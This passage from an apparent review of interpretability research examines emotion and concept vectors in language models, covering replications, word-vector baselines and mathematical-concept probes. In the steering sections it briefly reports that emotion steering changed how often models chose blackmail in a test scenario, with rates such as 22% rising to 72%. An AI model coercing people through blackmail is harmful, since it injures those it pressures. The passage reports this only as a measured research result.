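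Attempts to reproduce the original checks have had mixed results. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) reports that the response to unnamed emotions, the effect of changing only a number and the correlation with preferences all carry over to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Hollowell failed to reproduce the response to unnamed emotions, as the intended emotion didn't have the highest score for any of the 12 scenarios. Some vectors scored high on everything, and after Hollowell subtracted each vector's average score, the intended emotion was among the top 15 for all 12 scenarios. But Hollowell chose this correction after seeing the failure and doesn't count the corrected scores as a result. The test also measured activations at the end of the user's message, where the signal had been weaker in Claude too.

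Steering has some independent support. Xing and colleagues added the vectors to the image tokens while a model looked at a face, again scaled to half the length of a typical activation. In one model, Qwen3-VL, this raised the log probability of the matching emotion word by 4.96 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 140, and lowered the log probability of the other emotions. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Vectors from stories worked about as well as vectors from images, although the cosine similarities between the two were only 0.15 to 0.31. Effects on more complex behaviour may be harder to reproduce. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* reports that steering changed how often Claude chose blackmail in a test. *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models*, a self-published replication in Gemma4-31B, found only modest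 effects, but the model already chose blackmail 86% of the time without steering.

### Changing the clean-up

Hollowell also compared the vectors before and after the neutral-text projection. In Gemma 2 27B, the projection removed 18% of their total squared length. A vector that loses that share still has a cosine of about 0.91 with its original version. The correlation with valence rose from 0.68 to 0.72, and the correlation with arousal rose from 0.62 to 0.67. This agrees with the original finding that the projection helps but isn't essential.

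The effect of changing the neutral text is still unknown. Hollowell used 500 neutral dialogues and van der Ben and colleagues used 40 neutral stories, but the two studies also used different models and emotional stories. The choice could matter because neutral text can vary in ways that overlap with emotion. If some of the dialogues were warmer than others, for example, the projection might remove part of the affection vector. Hollowell cites *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), which compared 21 emotions, for the finding that other differences in implementation can reduce the agreement between studies to a correlation of 0.02 or 0.03.

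The clean-up didn't remove every confound. Hollowell searched 47,274 ordinary documents for the token that scored highest on each vector. For 90 of the 171 vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Eight of the ten vectors related to joy scored highest on the same token, a digit in an anonymised chat where "NAME_1" stood for somebody's name. The passages around these tokens usually fit the emotion, but most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked highly for both. Random directions scored highest on numbers, punctuation, spaces and function words even more often, 66% of the time, so the problem comes partly from looking only at extreme scores. A researcher who wants to know where a text expresses an emotion should look at whole passages rather than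 the highest-scoring token.

### The challenge from word vectors

If stories about grief use different words from stories about joy, a method based only on vocabulary should be able to tell them apart. Barenholtz (2026) tested this in *World Properties without World Models* with static word vectors, the kind used in the king and queen analogy. Each story's representation was the average of its words' vectors, so word order and context had no effect.

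Barenholtz then followed the original recipe, including the projection. The difference vector for an emotion before the projection is

Σ (fₑ(w) − f̄(w))·w

The sum is over all words, and w is a word's vector. fₑ(w) is the word's average share of the text in stories about emotion e, and f̄(w) is the average of that share over the comparison emotions. The resulting vector therefore contains only differences in vocabulary.

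Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used another researcher's set, which a small Qwen model had written from the same prompt. The set covered 12 emotions and 100 topics. Some stories were removed for breaking the rules, almost all because they named an emotion. That left 709 stories, with 41 to 91 per emotion. The topics were therefore no longer exactly balanced, but the test used 25 topics that were not used to build the vectors.

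| Word vectors | AUROC, built from stories | AUROC, emotion word alone | Correct emotion out of 12, built from stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 0.75 | 42% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.78 | 48% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.80 | 51% |

Always choosing the most common emotion would have been right 11% of the time. In the third column, each direction is the static vector for an emotion word, such as "sad", minus the average for the other emotion words, with no stories used to build it. Even these directions separated the emotions fairly well in stories that never use the word.

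The ban on naming an emotion therefore achieves less than it seems to. In one of Anthropic's examples for "desperate", a man faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife. The story doesn't contain the word, but many of its words often occur near "desperate" in ordinary text. Barenholtz found the same in Reddit comments. Removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the average AUROC for 27 emotions by only about 0.01.

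Carefully matched texts may also have this problem. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) pairs emotional scenarios that contain no emotion words with neutral versions, but warns that its texts about loathing may still reveal the emotion through indirect associations, as when a character calls a child a "scheduling problem".

Averages of word vectors can also identify the emotion in new stories that cover new topics and don't name the emotion. An emotion vector's success on this test therefore doesn't show that the model has an abstract concept of the emotion. This limitation applies to the vectors' responses to stories and probably to many of the 12 scenarios.

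This doesn't show that Claude's vectors contain only vocabulary, because Barenholtz had no activations from Claude to compare on the same stories. Language models did better than averaged word vectors in a related test that compared them directly on sentences describing pain. The word vectors separated these from other sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, while 25 language models reached 0.91 to 1.00. The word vectors were worst at distinguishing pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71). Hollowell's replication also included a vocabulary baseline, which used the same stories but only the token vectors from Gemma's lookup table, before any layer had run. The correlation with valence was 0.48 for this baseline and 0.72 at the main layer. Much of the valence pattern is therefore already present in the vocabulary, and the network strengthens it.

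Barenholtz acknowledges that the challenge does not cover the Tylenol dose test. In an average of n word vectors, replacing one number with another changes the result by (y − x)/n, where x and y are the vectors for the old and new numbers. This change is the same in every sentence of that length, whether the number is a painkiller dose in milligrams or a count of steps on a walk. A response specific to dangerous doses therefore requires the words to interact. Running the same numbers through a harmless sentence would test whether the response is specific to danger, because a vector that only tracked large numbers would respond in both sentences.

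The comparison with static word vectors doesn't cover the steering results either. A static word vector can show what information the vocabulary contains, but not whether Claude uses that information to choose between two activities. The steering results are still ambiguous, because a vector made partly of plot and vocabulary could produce its effect through its emotional part alone. Barenholtz concludes that evidence about the model itself is most likely to come from steering and from prompts that change only a number.

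### What vectors for mathematical concepts miss

Emotions have no exact definitions, so it is hard to check whether their vectors leave anything out. Relations between mathematical concepts can be stated exactly, and Gangloff (November 2026) used this to test the same kind of vector in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*. A language model wrote up to 90 texts for each of 201 mathematical concepts. Gangloff averaged the activations at the last token of each concept's texts and subtracted the average over all concepts.

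Some concepts include others. Every abelian group, for example, is a group, but not every group is abelian. (A group is a set with an operation such as addition; it is abelian if the order of the two elements never matters.) A text about abelian groups is thus also about groups, while a text about groups need not concern abelian ones. Gangloff measured how strongly the texts for concept c score on the vector for concept c′, relative to that concept's own texts. Apart from a small correction for texts that helped to build the vector, this ratio is

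r(c → c′) = (v_c · v_c′) / ‖v_c′‖²

Swapping the concepts doesn't change the numerator. If the numerator is positive, the ratio is larger in the right direction only when the more general concept has the shorter vector, and nothing in the method ensures this.

The vectors captured how closely related two concepts were, with scores falling steadily as the number of steps between concepts increased. But the ratio was larger in the right direction for only 54 to 59% of 520 pairs, depending on the model and layer, which is not reliably better than chance. Texts also did not score higher on a concept that includes theirs than on an unrelated concept the same number of steps away. Word statistics from the texts captured relatedness at least as well as the vectors did, and after Gangloff removed what those statistics could explain, no trace of relatedness remained in the vectors. The word statistics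 were also much better at matching texts to their concepts, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for the vectors.

The models did represent some of the missing information. Gangloff trained a linear probe on statements of the form "x is a c" and tested it on near misses, such as the claim that a non-abelian group is abelian. The probe separated near misses from true statements with an AUROC of about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and about 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter model. Its training data included no examples about the concept being tested, and the same kind of probe trained on word counts failed.

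Steering with mathematical concepts also worked less well than steering with emotions. Adding a concept's vector changed the text only within a narrow range of strengths, and only where the concept was already relevant. Gangloff contrasts this with one scenario in the Claude study, where an emotion vector a twentieth as long as a typical activation raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. Gangloff also built vectors for 48 emotions, and these pointed more towards the direction that makes the model write the concept's name than the mathematical vectors did. One possible reason is that an emotion sets the tone of a whole passage and so affects almost any next word, whereas the next word in a mathematical text is often a connecting word that has little to do with the concept.

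Gangloff also built vectors with a different subtraction. The models were asked questions such as "Is x an abelian group?", and the activation was taken at the name of x, before the question mentions the concept. Each new vector was the average activation for objects that belong to the concept minus the average for objects that don't. On texts about objects not used to build them, the new vectors separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for the original vectors. The original vectors' poor results were therefore partly due to the choice of texts, tokens and comparator. The new vectors still failed the hardest test, in which both objects in a pair belong to a broader concept but only one belongs to a narrower concept. They ranked the correct object higher in at most two of the six pairs.
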